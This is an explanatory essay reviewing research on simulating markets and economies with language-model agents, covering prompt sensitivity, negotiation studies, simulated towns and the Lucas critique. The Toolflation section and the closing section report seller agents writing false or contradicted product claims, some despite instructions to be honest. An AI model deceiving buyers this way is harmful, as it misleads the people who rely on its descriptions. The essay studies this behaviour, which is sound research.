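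Some of the mismatch comes from the small human sample. When Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people into two random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, almost as much as the simulated correlations typically differed from the human one (0.26). The sample is also too small to show which set-up is best. The set-up that came closest to the human correlation in one half of the sample (0.169 against 0.165) produced a correlation of −0.02 in the other half, where the human correlation was 0.357.

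The second test used 500 people and a 2023 study by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, which had compared the associations between survey answers in real and simulated data. The original simulation's associations had a correlation of 0.72 with the human ones. Cummins tried 66 set-ups, and the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 among the usable ones. This time, the set-up that did best on half of the people also did well on the other half, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.80 respectively.

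Cummins therefore recommends that researchers decide in advance what counts as a good match, choose the set-up using one part of the human data and test it on the rest. The exact ranges may not carry over from surveys to simulated markets, where researchers face different choices, but at least as many. The prisoner's dilemma experiments covered three persona formats, three descriptions of the game, four memory formats and four models, giving 144 possible combinations. Ye and colleagues mostly changed one thing at a time, so the effects of combining these changes are largely unknown.

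### A number in the prompt

In bargaining, one number in the prompt can affect the results more than anything else. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) used nine models to run 9,840 negotiations between simulated firms. The seller makes a product for 30 per unit and the buyer resells it for 60, but only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds.

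The prompt gives both sides' discount factors, which represent patience. A factor of 0.9 means that a profit in the next round is worth 90% of the same profit now. These factors explained 90% of the variation that the experiment's deliberate changes produced in how the two sides divided the gains.

Economic theory also predicts a large effect. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining, where neither side has secrets, the side that proposes first gets:

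share = (1 − other side's factor) / (1 − own factor × other side's factor)

A buyer who goes first with a discount factor of 0.9, against a seller with 0.4, gets 0.6 / 0.64, or 94% of the gains. If the factors are swapped, the buyer gets 0.1 / 0.64, or 16%. So it was reasonable for the models to respond strongly to the discount factors.

Unusually, a firm can choose how patient its agent is by setting the discount factor in the prompt. A round between two agents takes seconds, so this factor need not match the firm's actual loss from a delay. Liang and Xu treat it as a setting that the firm can adjust to get a better deal. Both agents in the experiment know both factors, but a real supplier would not normally see the one in its customer's prompt.

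The choice of model also affected how buyers and sellers divided the gains. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself under the standard prompts, buyers got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Greater ability did not always help, as the most capable Qwen model was the weakest seller when it faced the leading models of the other two companies.

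In Project Deal, by contrast, Anthropic found that the model mattered more than the instructions. Agents whose owners asked for hard bargaining did not get significantly better prices, after adjusting for the higher prices those owners wanted from the start. But the same item sold for $2.68 more when the seller's agent was Claude Opus 4.5 rather than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the median price was $12. The two findings are compatible, because an instruction about tone is much vaguer than a number that defines the agent's payoff. With 69 people, the trial could also have missed a moderate effect of the instructions.

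### Auditing a claim about agents

Ye and colleagues propose TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), a checklist of things to vary. Its design half covers the model, the agents' goals and attributes, how they form beliefs, their memory, the rules of interaction, any intervention under study, the structure of the environment, and the population. Its description half covers format, the order and placement of instructions, wording, how the history appears, and the order of otherwise identical interactions.

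Nobody could test every prompt, model and set-up for every study. One suggestion is to start with the design choices most closely tied to the claimed mechanism, try a wide range of alternatives for each, and use several model families before generalising about language models. A claim meant to guide policy needs more testing than one that only suggests a hypothesis.

Their five-step audit card then leads to a verdict on one specific claim. The verdict depends on whether each change is "context-relevant", meaning that it corresponds to something meaningful in the real situation. One could apply the card to a claim that someone might draw from Liang and Xu's overall average, in which buyers got 53.5% of the gains: "When language models negotiate supply contracts, buyers get more than half of the gains."

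1. State the claim and what must stay true. Here, the buyer's average share must remain above 50%.
2. List the changes and judge their relevance. If the models represent deployed agents, the company that made them is a relevant feature of the market. If they represent human negotiators, it is an accident of the simulation.
3. Write down the alternatives, the number of runs and the criterion before seeing any results. It is too late for that here, which weakens the verdict.
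4. Report what changed. The buyer's share was 70% with Qwen but 40% with OpenAI's models. Allowing only numerical offers, without messages, raised it from 41.9% to 51.3% for GPT-5-mini. Liang and Xu's additional experiments did not include a change in the format of the persona.
5. Limit the claim accordingly. As a claim about deployed agents it is "scope-limited", because it holds for some companies' models and not others. As a claim about people it is "implementation-sensitive", because it depends on a choice that has nothing to do with people.

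The other two possible verdicts are "robust" and "inconclusive". A narrower claim, that buyers do best with Qwen models and worst with OpenAI's, comes closer to being robust, because the order stayed the same without messages and without discounting. But "inconclusive" is the safer verdict for now, because nobody has tried the prompts in another format, and changing the format changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points.

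### Isn't every method sensitive?

Ye and colleagues argue that simulations with language models need their own standard checks for sensitivity. One might object that this holds language models to a special standard, since survey results also depend on question wording and the results of traditional ABMs depend on their parameters. Ye and colleagues agree that all methods are sensitive, and say that other fields have developed standard checks for this reason.

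That is a good argument for audits, but it doesn't show that language models are worse than other methods. The stronger evidence that they are worse is how irregular their sensitivity is. Nobody has explained why GPT-5.2 stops cooperating when its persona is written as bullet points and resumes when the same words are in a table. Without an explanation, we can predict little about how a model will behave with a fourth format from tests of three others.

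Testing every combination of choices costs little for small games. One condition of the prisoner's dilemma takes 600 model calls, because two agents play ten rounds in each of 30 runs. If a call cost a tenth of a cent, all 144 combinations would cost about $86. Simulating a market with thousands of agents costs more, so a researcher has to test a few choices and report which ones remain untested.

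### When the real agents are just as sensitive

If GPT-5.2 represents a person, its reaction to bullet points is an error unless people reading the same texts would react the same way, but if it represents a trading agent that runs on GPT-5.2, the reaction is part of how the real agent behaves. The prompt is part of such an agent, so a company could alter the outcome of its negotiations by reformatting its agent's instructions, without meaning to change its strategy. Pricing agents may also be sensitive to their prompts, since small changes in wording can affect how high simulated ones keep their prices.

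Results vary with who writes the prompt. For *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra had people write instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf, and compared the outcomes with those of people negotiating directly. The agents' outcomes varied at least as much as the people's. Who had written the instructions mattered as much as shared information or code, and often more. A simulation that gives every buyer the same prompt would miss this variation, even if it used the right model.

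Researchers could collect real prompts, but these will change as people learn what works. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a contest in which participants repeatedly refined their agents' prompts, and the agents held more than 180,000 negotiations. Firms with money at stake will presumably refine their prompts too, and may discard those that do badly.

Even an accurate count of the prompts in use would not be enough for a forecast. Suppose that half of the agents in a market have GPT-5.2's paragraph, half have its bullets, and they meet at random. In a quarter of the pairs, both agents will have the paragraph and cooperate 98% of the time. In another quarter, both will have the bullets and cooperate 23% of the time. The remaining half will be mixed pairs, which Ye and colleagues did not test because they always gave both agents the same format. Depending on how the mixed pairs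 behave, cooperation in the whole market could be from 30% to 80%.

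## Do simulated whole economies respond to shocks as real ones do?

In an economy, one person's spending is another person's income. When tourists stop visiting a town, restaurants cut shifts, and their staff spend less in shops. Economists call the initial event a shock. To predict how far its effects spread, a simulation needs both plausible households and the right links between households, firms, wages and prices.

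The tests that simulated economies of language models have passed were mostly hard to fail, because the regularities they reproduce often follow from formulas in the code. In a simulated town where the agents themselves could change prices and wages, a tourism boom didn't raise either.

### Two decisions a month

*Large Language Model-Empowered Agents for Simulating Macroeconomic Activities* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simulation now known as EconAgent, which later researchers use as their main comparison. GPT-3.5 simulates 100 households whose ages and wages follow US data for 2018. Every month for 20 simulated years, each household decides how willing it is to work and what share of its money to spend on the economy's only product, "essential goods".

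Ordinary code does the rest. Each household that works adds 168 hours' worth of goods to a common stock, and the code compares this stock with what households want to buy:

imbalance = (demand − stock) / the larger of the two

If demand is 100 and the stock is 80, the imbalance is 0.2. The price then rises by a random amount of up to 2%, and wages by up to 1%. If the stock is larger than demand, both fall. The code also collects taxes and sets the interest rate.

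Prices rise in a shortage whatever the language model does. There are no firms, so nobody can lose a job. A household counts as unemployed in any month it doesn't work, and whether it works depends only on its own stated willingness. Even so, its next prompt includes the words "became unemployed".

Inflation stayed between −5% and 5% after the third year, and unemployment was generally between 2% and 12%. Households that followed traditional hand-written rules produced much larger swings. Li and colleagues also reported two well-known regularities. Output grew more slowly when unemployment rose (Okun's law, with a correlation of −0.918), and wages rose more slowly when unemployment was high (the Phillips curve, −0.619).

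### Coin tosses obey Okun's law

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, rebuilt EconAgent and checked whether these regularities depend on the agents' behaviour at all. Okun's law doesn't, because output depends only on how many households work:

output = number of workers × 168

Output is 15,960 with 95 of the 100 households at work and 15,120 with 90. When Itkin replaced the language model with a coin toss that decided whether each household worked, the correlation was −0.998, even stronger than GPT-3.5's. The law could fail in a real economy, where output also depends on equipment, hours and productivity, but not in EconAgent. Matching it is therefore no more evidence that the households are realistic than high efficiency was evidence that Gode and Sunder's random traders were intelligent.

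### Did EconAgent reproduce the Phillips curve?

The Phillips curve is a better test, but researchers disagree about whether EconAgent passed it. In a footnote, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues write that it captured Okun's law but not the Phillips curve. The original paper, however, reports a negative and statistically significant correlation for EconAgent, and a curve sloping the wrong way for the hand-written rules. The footnote seems to misdescribe that paper.

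Later attempts have been less consistent. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *EconAI*, compared EconAgent with their own simulation, using GPT-4o-mini, and found that EconAgent failed at least one of the two tests. They don't say which, but it was presumably the Phillips curve, since Okun's law is almost guaranteed to hold.

Itkin's results suggest why the answer varies. Itkin collected a few thousand decisions from a DeepSeek model, fitted a simple formula to them, and let the formula make the households' decisions. The Phillips correlation depended on whether the model reasoned before answering and on how dramatically the prompt described inflation:

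| | Plain wording | Dramatic wording |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | −0.43 | +0.04 |
| With reasoning | −0.73 | −0.66 |

With a terse prompt, the correlation also strengthened from −0.34 to −0.61 when the number of households rose from 20 to 500. Itkin concludes that the exact value reflects the model and prompt. A result of −0.6 therefore provides little information about the labour market.

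The cause of the curve is also uncertain. Li and colleagues thought it arose because households spend less when unemployment is high. Itkin's version could reach the published figure if households became more willing to work as prices rose, but the one spending rule Itkin tried reached only about −0.43.

### Shocks in EconAgent's successors

Liu and colleagues also tested a shock. From March 2020 in the simulation, they told every agent that the United States had declared a national emergency over COVID-19, and changed nothing else. Unemployment jumped, then fell partway but stayed high through 2021. They take this as evidence that a sentence in the prompt is enough to transmit a shock, but don't claim the numbers are accurate. However, GPT-4o-mini's training data include what happened to jobs in 2020, so the agents may have reproduced that history. A shock absent from the training data would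 be a fairer test.

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimCity*, tested less familiar shocks in an economy of up to 1,000 households, where language models also run the firms and set prices and wages. When they halved the prices of 7 of the 44 goods, prices gradually returned to their old levels. When they replaced every job requirement for physical labour with one for computer skills, a lasting income gap opened between the two groups of workers. Both results are sensible, but the second follows almost directly from the change. The code also blocked extreme decisions by firms, such as changing a price by several orders of magnitude. Feng and colleagues say they have not calibrated the simulation to real data and that it is not a prediction of reality.

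A simulation's rules can build in its results even when the population is large. In *AIvilization v0*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a public simulation with tens of thousands of agents. They count the correlation between education and wealth (0.648) among its realistic features, but the rules require agents to have education to enter occupations, which would tend to produce such a correlation however the agents behaved.

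### A boom that never reached the workers

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulation that leaves more decisions to its agents. It places 100 agents in a town modelled on the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses and 3,981 priced menu items. Agents can walk around, buy food, work shifts, pay one another and talk, and those who own a business can also set its prices and pay its wages. The code tracks every rupee, so money can't appear or vanish unnoticed. Regmi and colleagues analysed 91 runs, most of which lasted two simulated weeks and used the model Qwen3.8-27B. All three researchers work for the company Karela Technologies, and they have released the data from the runs but not the simulation software.

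They compared runs in which 0.5 tourists arrived per hour with runs in which 6 did, a twelvefold difference:

| | 0.5 tourists per hour | 6 tourists per hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses that traded | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per trading business | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items with a changed price | 0.27% | 0.32% | about 1.2 |

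Revenue rose 4.62-fold because there were 1.50 times as many trading businesses and the average revenue of each was 3.07 times as high. The small differences in wages and price changes could easily be due to chance. Wages fell from 90% to 20% of revenue because businesses kept almost all of the extra money.

Regmi and colleagues then tested whether money would circulate if it went straight to residents. They gave 20 randomly chosen agents 5,000 rupees each, about a fifth of the typical agent's wealth. Thirteen days later, the agents still had 96.7% of it. They had spent an average of 2,096 rupees on purchases, compared with 1,896 for agents who received nothing, so they spent about 4% of the grant, or 3% judging by the change in their wealth. For human households, Regmi and colleagues cite a range of 20% to 50%.

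Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. Based on the test result for purchases, the true share could be as high as roughly 11%, which is still well below the human range.

### Passive agents or a rigid town?

Regmi and colleagues describe the agents as savers who rarely use their powers. In a typical run, only about 18 of the agents' roughly 28,000 actions set a price. The agents also adapted poorly. About 97% of their invitations to talk failed, mostly because of a limit on simultaneous conversations, and they kept sending invitations even though the error message gave the reason.

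The design of the town could explain much of the same result. In the simulation, wages don't automatically rise when more businesses trade or when each business earns more. A real restaurant with three times as many customers needs more staff, so its wage bill rises even if hourly pay doesn't. Up to 458 businesses traded in the simulated town, which had only 100 residents to staff them, so most of the businesses can't have needed a resident on duty to make a sale.

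The number of residents also limits how many prices could change. If each owner has one business, at most 100 of the 762 businesses had anyone who could change a price, and together they would have had roughly 540 menu items. About 12 items changed price per run, which is 0.3% of all items but at least 2% of items at businesses with an owner. That is still low, though few real restaurants would change their menu prices within two weeks of getting busier.

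The comparison with human spending is also uneven. One of the human studies that Regmi and colleagues cite, on the US tax rebates of 2001, measured spending over three months, while the simulation measured it over thirteen days. To match even the bottom of the human range, the agents would have had to spend 1,000 rupees more than their neighbours, or about 50% more. The only purchases the paper names are food, and people don't usually eat 50% more after a windfall.

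Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the steady prices are partly a product of the design and that they haven't separated its effect from that of the agents' own behavior. They suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when business is good, but they didn't test this. If wages then rose with revenue, the main obstacle would have been that owners hadn't considered raising them. Until someone runs this test, the results are only weak evidence about language models in general, though they are good evidence about this particular town.

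EconAgent and the Pokhara town thus give opposite results on prices for reasons that have little to do with how sellers behave. EconAgent's prices respond to demand because a formula changes them every month, while Pokhara's stay the same unless an owner decides to change them. Forecasting inflation requires knowing how quickly real sellers react, which neither simulation shows.

### Two weeks or half a year?

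Regmi and colleagues also let some towns run for longer, without changing tourism or handing out money. They ranked agents by wealth at the start and the end and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if nobody changes place:

| Simulated time | Runs | Correlation | Agents who moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.964 | 21% |
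| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.832 | 45% |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.752 | 46% |

After two weeks, the distribution of wealth looks fixed. After half a year, nearly half of the agents have moved to a different wealth group, compared with the 80% expected if wealth were reshuffled at random. The last row comes from a single run, so Regmi and colleagues rely mainly on the finding that every 12-week run had a lower correlation than every 2-week run.

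Some decline is unsurprising, because small changes in rank add up. If the correlation had kept falling at its two-week rate, it would have been about 0.80 after 12 weeks and 0.62 after 26. Extrapolating from the short runs would have correctly predicted a decline but overestimated its size by the end. Without figures for a human town over the same period, we can't tell whether the simulated wealth ranking changes too slowly or too quickly.

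The same caution applies to the study's main results. Every run that varied tourism or included cash handouts lasted two weeks, so the study can't show whether wages would have caught up by the third month. Even 20 years can be too short. When Li and colleagues extended an EconAgent simulation by five years, unemployment returned to a lower level after the twentieth year.

### Changing the model and removing memory

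When Regmi and colleagues replaced Qwen with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, all eight outcomes they compared changed. Median wealth fell by 22.9%, and the share of agents who changed place in the wealth ranking rose by 62.4%. The direction of each outcome's change was the same in all nine matched pairs of runs, which would happen by chance 0.4% of the time for any one outcome (2 × ½⁹). *Shachi* (2025) also reports that EconAgent's economy developed differently with different models.

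Part of the Pokhara difference may be technical. The new model needed a longer output limit and repairs to the software that reads its commands, and its economic actions still failed more than twice as often as Qwen's. Agents whose purchases and work shifts fail more often may end up poorer even if their preferences are the same.

The eight outcomes also didn't include wages, prices or spending from the grant. Regmi and colleagues write that systems like theirs will concentrate windfalls at firms however capable the model is, but they gave grants only to Qwen agents and didn't test this with a more capable model.

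Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on any economic outcome. But the comparison had only six matched pairs, and an effect would have counted as significant only if all six had moved in the same direction, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. In *EconAI*, by contrast, unemployment fluctuated sharply when Liu and colleagues removed the agents' record of past events. Whether memory matters probably depends on what else the prompt tells the agents about the economy.

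### Comparisons with real households

None of these simulations was compared, step by step, with how a known shock moved through a real economy. In *HouseholdBench*, Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues (2026) tested the first step, the household's response. They gave 13 language models the histories of real American households and asked, for example, how much each household would spend after the 2008 stimulus payments or after a job loss. On numerical questions like these, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, had an error 13.6% smaller than a forecast of no response. The models did equally well on data released after their training, so they probably weren't reproducing memorized survey records.

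Current models can therefore partly predict how households respond to shocks, but not well enough to serve as the basis for a simulated economy. Across most of the benchmark, a conventional statistical model trained on the same surveys did better. Huang and colleagues also found that language models' predictions are consistently too high on some questions and too low on others, and simulating more households wouldn't cancel out these errors.

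Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, avoided this problem by training their simulated households directly on survey data instead of using a language model to play them. Their forecasts for 2024 were within 0.8% of actual output and consumption, which is easier than it sounds because these totals seldom change much in a year. The model predicted the 2020 downturn less well. But when Mi and colleagues fed in the fall in working hours, the simulated economy reproduced the drop in consumption and output, the rise in public debt relative to output, and the rebound that followed. This is a much stronger test than reproducing a Phillips curve, because the simulation has to get several consequences of one event right.

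A shop has a more direct reason to worry if it lets an agent like those in Pokhara set its prices, because the agent may keep prices the same while sales triple. The unspent grants matter less to such a shop, since a deployed agent spends its owner's money as the owner instructs.

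## Is prediction easier when the simulated agents are the same software as the deployed ones?

The simulated town in Pokhara is weak evidence about Nepalese shopkeepers because nobody knows how closely language models resemble shopkeepers. A company that wants an agent to run its shop can avoid that problem by putting the agent itself into the simulation.

This is the main argument for deployed-agent simulation. Whenever a language-model agent acts, it draws the action from a probability distribution:

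P(action | model, instructions, tools, history)

The vertical bar means "given", and the history is everything the agent has read and done so far. All four are data or code, so a researcher with access can copy them. An exact copy will accept a $9 offer as often as the deployed agent would in the same situation. The researcher doesn't need to know why, whereas the builders of traditional ABMs had to guess each trader's rule.

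Copies also allow experiments that are impossible with people. A researcher can make the same offer a thousand times to an agent that has no memory of earlier offers, or save a market halfway through and continue it under two different rules. *MiniCorp* (2026), which puts agents in charge of a company in a simulated market, uses saved starting points this way to test interventions.

But the formula describes a single action. What happens in a market also depends on its rules and on everyone else in it:

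P(outcome | rules, mix of agents)

The mix of agents is defined by which models take part, their instructions and tools, and their proportions. An exact copy of a deployed agent shows how that agent responds to a given history, but not which histories it will encounter.

### A market for real tools

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that comes close to simulating a market with its actual software. It studies tools that collect data from websites, such as the price or rating of a product on Amazon. Agents choose a tool by reading its description, which can be up to 300 characters long. Tang and colleagues took ten Amazon tools and ten Instagram tools from a real online store and ran each one on 30 products or accounts, checking for 12 pieces of information. This showed them which tools could answer each of 360 questions per platform. On Amazon, a buyer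 who picked tools at random would get an answer 28% of the time, and one who chose perfectly would get an answer 98% of the time.

The buyers were two commercial agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each tool also had a seller agent, which saw a sample of its tool's output, all ten current descriptions, and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the previous round. The seller's only instruction was to get its tool chosen more often, and it could rewrite the tool's description or keep it. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with five different models as sellers, each running in its developer's agent software.

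With all five models, the sellers added claims, including some about data that their tools usually failed to return. With four of the models, this did the buyers little harm. The sellers' final descriptions contained an average of at most 0.8 claims that the seller's own sample contradicted. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average was 4.7 on Amazon, and the descriptions became so similar that buyers resorted to choosing tools by their position in the list. The buyers' success rate dropped from 89% to about 30% on Amazon and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

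If a future market were equally likely to run on any of the five seller models, the expected success rate on Amazon would be about 77%. That average would be a poor forecast for any particular market, because the simulated markets ended near 89% or 30%.

Tang and colleagues copied the models and the software around them, but they wrote the sellers' instruction themselves. They also hid names, prices and usage figures from the buyers, and gave the sellers no memory of earlier rounds. Only the descriptions could change what buyers chose, so the cause of the drop is clear. But in a real store, a buyer might avoid a tool that few others use. A vendor might also tell its agent to be honest, although Tang and colleagues cite a simulation in which merchant agents made false claims despite such an instruction.

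### What nobody can copy in advance

Future customers haven't written their instructions yet, so a simulation has to invent those instructions. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes a test in which Seshadri and colleagues had agents handle retail tasks for real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and for simulated customers. The agents' success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulated customers were more polite than real ones and asked more questions. Testing with them underestimated the agents' performance on difficult tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

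The agent's history also includes messages from sellers, some of whom will try to cheat it. Suppose only one in 1,000 ways of phrasing a false claim deceives the agent. A simulation that picks phrasings at random will show a failure rate of 0.1%, but a dishonest seller who finds a phrasing that works can use it every time.

The scaffold is easier to copy, at least for the firm that wrote it. A simulation can't leave it out, because the results can depend on it. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) found that an apparently strong benefit from restricting what agents could do in a simulated market depended largely on the scaffold.

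No single firm knows the whole mix of agents, and there are too many possible mixes to test them all. Ouyang and Sui built their mixed markets from two models at a time, with 12 traders running on each. Their 14 models can form 91 pairs or 3,003 groups of six, and varying the proportions or the prompts would add more combinations. Changing a single trader could start a bubble in the forecasting markets described earlier.

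Models also change quickly. *Artificial Institutions*, published in August 2026, tested four models from 2025. By October, Tang and colleagues' buyers were running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A firm can rerun its simulation before it switches models, but not with models that its competitors haven't adopted yet.

### When the rules change, so do the agents

Firms will also redesign their agents in response to the market. Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique. In 1976, Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, criticised the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. In simplified form, such a model is:

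next state of the economy = F(current state, policy, parameters, chance)

Economists estimated a model's parameters from past data, changed the policy in the model and ran it forward. Lucas objected that the parameters summarise people's decisions, which change when the policy changes.

One of Lucas's examples is household spending. In Milton Friedman's theory, households spend a fixed share of their permanent income, the steady yearly income that would be worth as much to them as the income they actually expect. Suppose the share is 90% and households value a dollar next year at 95 cents today. A lasting raise of $1,000 a year increases permanent income by $1,000, so households spend $900 more per year. A single payment of $1,000 increases permanent income by only 5% of the payment, or $50 a year, so they spend $45 more per year. An economist with data mostly on lasting raises would estimate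 that people spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, and would overestimate the effect of a one-off payment on yearly spending twentyfold.

The same model could still forecast the next few months well, because people usually adapt slowly and forecasters keep adjusting their equations to recent data. Lucas therefore argued that forecasting well in the short term is no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy.

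Horton and colleagues think language models are less vulnerable to this critique than traditional ABMs, because a model can read and reason about a change instead of following a fixed rule. That is an advantage, but the agent still reasons within instructions and tools that other people chose. Suppose a marketplace starts ranking sellers by how quickly they reply. Copies of today's seller agents might behave as before because their prompts don't mention speed, while the firms that own the real agents switch to faster models. The mix of agents in the second formula therefore depends on the rules, so a simulation that changes the rules but keeps the mix will miss part of the effect.

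*Toolflation* shows how large that part can be. Someone who copied the buyer agents exactly but assumed the tools would keep their original descriptions would have missed the whole drop in the buyers' success rate.

Tang and colleagues could measure this because they simulated the rewriting too. Other researchers can do the same, but they have to assume what firms will try to achieve and how often they will revise their agents. They are then guessing about human behaviour again, which copying the software was supposed to avoid. Adaptation may also be faster than Lucas expected, since changing a prompt takes minutes. A simulation can also cause the change that makes its forecast wrong. For example, a firm that sees its simulated agent haggle until the market closes will probably add a deadline to the prompt.

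### The same dealers in two places

Economists have had a similar dispute about laboratory experiments. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, Levitt and List (2007) compare their argument to the Lucas critique. They name five things that can make people act differently in a laboratory: moral concerns, scrutiny by others, the context of the decision, who chooses to take part, and how much money is at stake.

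Their best example is an experiment by List with dealers in sports cards. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, although nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to dealers at a card show, where the dealers didn't know that anyone was studying them. When the dealers thought a buyer couldn't have the card graded or was unlikely to return, the card's quality had little relationship to the price offered.

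This is close to a human version of the same-software argument, because the traders came from the same group in both places and still behaved differently. Copying an agent puts the right kind of trader in the simulation, but other differences can remain. An agent has no money of its own to lose, but its owner will probably write more careful instructions for a $10,000 purchase than for a $10 one. Scrutiny could also matter if the model detects that it is in a simulation. Levitt and List also point out that sophisticated participants in real markets design the institutions to exploit other people's quirks, which nobody does in the laboratory.

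*The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) summarises a reply to Levitt and List by the economist Colin Camerer, who later co-authored Henning and colleagues' study of simulated share traders. Camerer argued that the five differences matter less than Levitt and List suggest, and that researchers can change an experiment to resemble a particular market more closely. He knew of no evidence that results from such experiments fail to carry over. He also argued that experiments need to match a particular setting if they are meant to inform policy, but not if they are meant to reveal general principles.

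Kessler and Vesterlund think both sides were arguing about the wrong thing, because most experiments aim to find the direction of an effect and not its size. They use a general formula from Armin Falk and James Heckman:

Y = f(X1, X2, …, XN)

Y is the outcome, X1 is what the experimenter changes, and the other Xs are everything else that affects Y. The direction of X1's effect carries over from simulation to deployment if increasing X1 always moves Y in the same direction and differences in the other Xs don't reverse the effect. The size carries over only under much stricter conditions, such as when X1's effect doesn't depend on the other Xs.

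Levitt and List had largely accepted this. In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, Al-Ubaydli and List (2013) restate their view that laboratory experiments are good at finding the direction of an effect but not at estimating its size precisely. The sports card example shows that even the direction can disappear, although some critics reply that the card market is unusual.

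In *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, List (2026) treats laboratory and field experiments as measuring different quantities, both of which researchers need. List also cites Holzmeister and colleagues' analysis of 86 studies, which found that experimental design and data analysis affected results more than the choice of participants did. This may not be true of language models, because replacing one model with another has often changed simulated markets completely. If it is true, simulating the same agents that will be deployed would improve predictions less than getting the simulation's design and analysis right.

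### One market under five sets of rules

*Artificial Institutions* varies both the rules and the model, so it shows which comparisons survive a change of agent. Its author, Maxim Chupilkin, gave four buyers values of 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible gain comes from three trades:

(100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 120

In the call market, everyone submits a sealed offer, and code pairs the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. In the posted-offer market, sellers name take-it-or-leave-it prices and each buyer chooses one seller, while in the posted-bid market the roles are reversed. In the double auction, traders arrive in random order and can accept an existing offer or make a new one. In bilateral bargaining, random pairs make one proposal each and trade if the proposals overlap. Chupilkin ran ten markets of five periods for each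 combination of rule and model, or 1,000 periods in total. The table gives allocative efficiency in per cent:

| Rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Posted offer | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Posted bid | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
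| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

The call market did better than both posted-price markets with every model, so the direction of the difference passes Kessler and Vesterlund's test, at least for these four models. The size of the difference does not, since the call market's lead over the posted-offer market ranges from 9 points with Claude to 32 with Gemini. The comparison between the call market and the double auction fails the test even on direction, because Claude did better in the double auction.

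Posted prices lost gains from trade mainly because too few trades took place, an average of about 1.5 instead of 3. This can happen when several buyers choose the same seller. For example, if the sellers ask for 45, 55, 70 and 90, and the three buyers with the highest values all choose the one asking for 45, there is only one trade because that seller has only one unit. That trade is worth at most 70 of the possible 120. A call market with the same asking prices and bids of 95, 85, 65 and 45 would produce two trades worth 115. An online shop with a full warehouse could serve all three buyers, so this loss might not occur there. It is more likely in sales of second-hand goods or a hotel's last room.

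The software blocked loss-making offers, as in Gode and Sunder's markets, so running random traders under each rule would show how much of the call market's lead comes from the code.

Prices alone would have been misleading, because they were closest to the competitive range of 65 to 70 in bilateral bargaining, where the most gains from trade went unrealized. Chupilkin used only one set of values and costs, with short prompts and general-purpose models, and treats the results as evidence that rules matter, not as stable estimates. Still, they show that copying an agent isn't enough if the simulated market has the wrong rules. A platform can copy its own rules exactly, but outsiders may not know how it ranks sellers or settles disputes.

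### Which claims carry over?

The claims that carry over best from simulation to deployment are about failures that appear across many models, mixes of models and rules. One such failure may be that seller agents overstate what they sell when buyers can't check it before buying. All five of Tang and colleagues' seller models did so to some degree. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, sellers running on GPT-5.1 behaved dishonestly even when they weren't told to maximise their own earnings. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o sellers misrepresented their goods when buyers' ratings were the only restraint on them.

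Lei and colleagues also tested a remedy called a warrant, a deposit that the seller loses if a buyer proves that the advertised quality was false:

profit = price of advertised quality − cost of true quality − lost deposit

Suppose a high-quality item sells for $10 and costs $6 to make, while a low-quality one costs $2. An honest seller earns $4, and a seller who passes off the low-quality item as high-quality earns $8. If the dishonest seller has posted a $9 deposit as a warrant and a buyer catches the deception, the seller loses $1 overall. Warrants reduced deception in the simulation, as they had in an earlier experiment with language-model sellers and human buyers. The effect appeared with two kinds of buyer, which is good evidence for its direction.

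Even here the claim has limits, because models differ. Tang and colleagues cite another study in which some models deceived their customers and others almost never did. Their own results suggest that a platform should expect exaggerated descriptions, but not necessarily harm to buyers, since buyers were unharmed with four of the five models.

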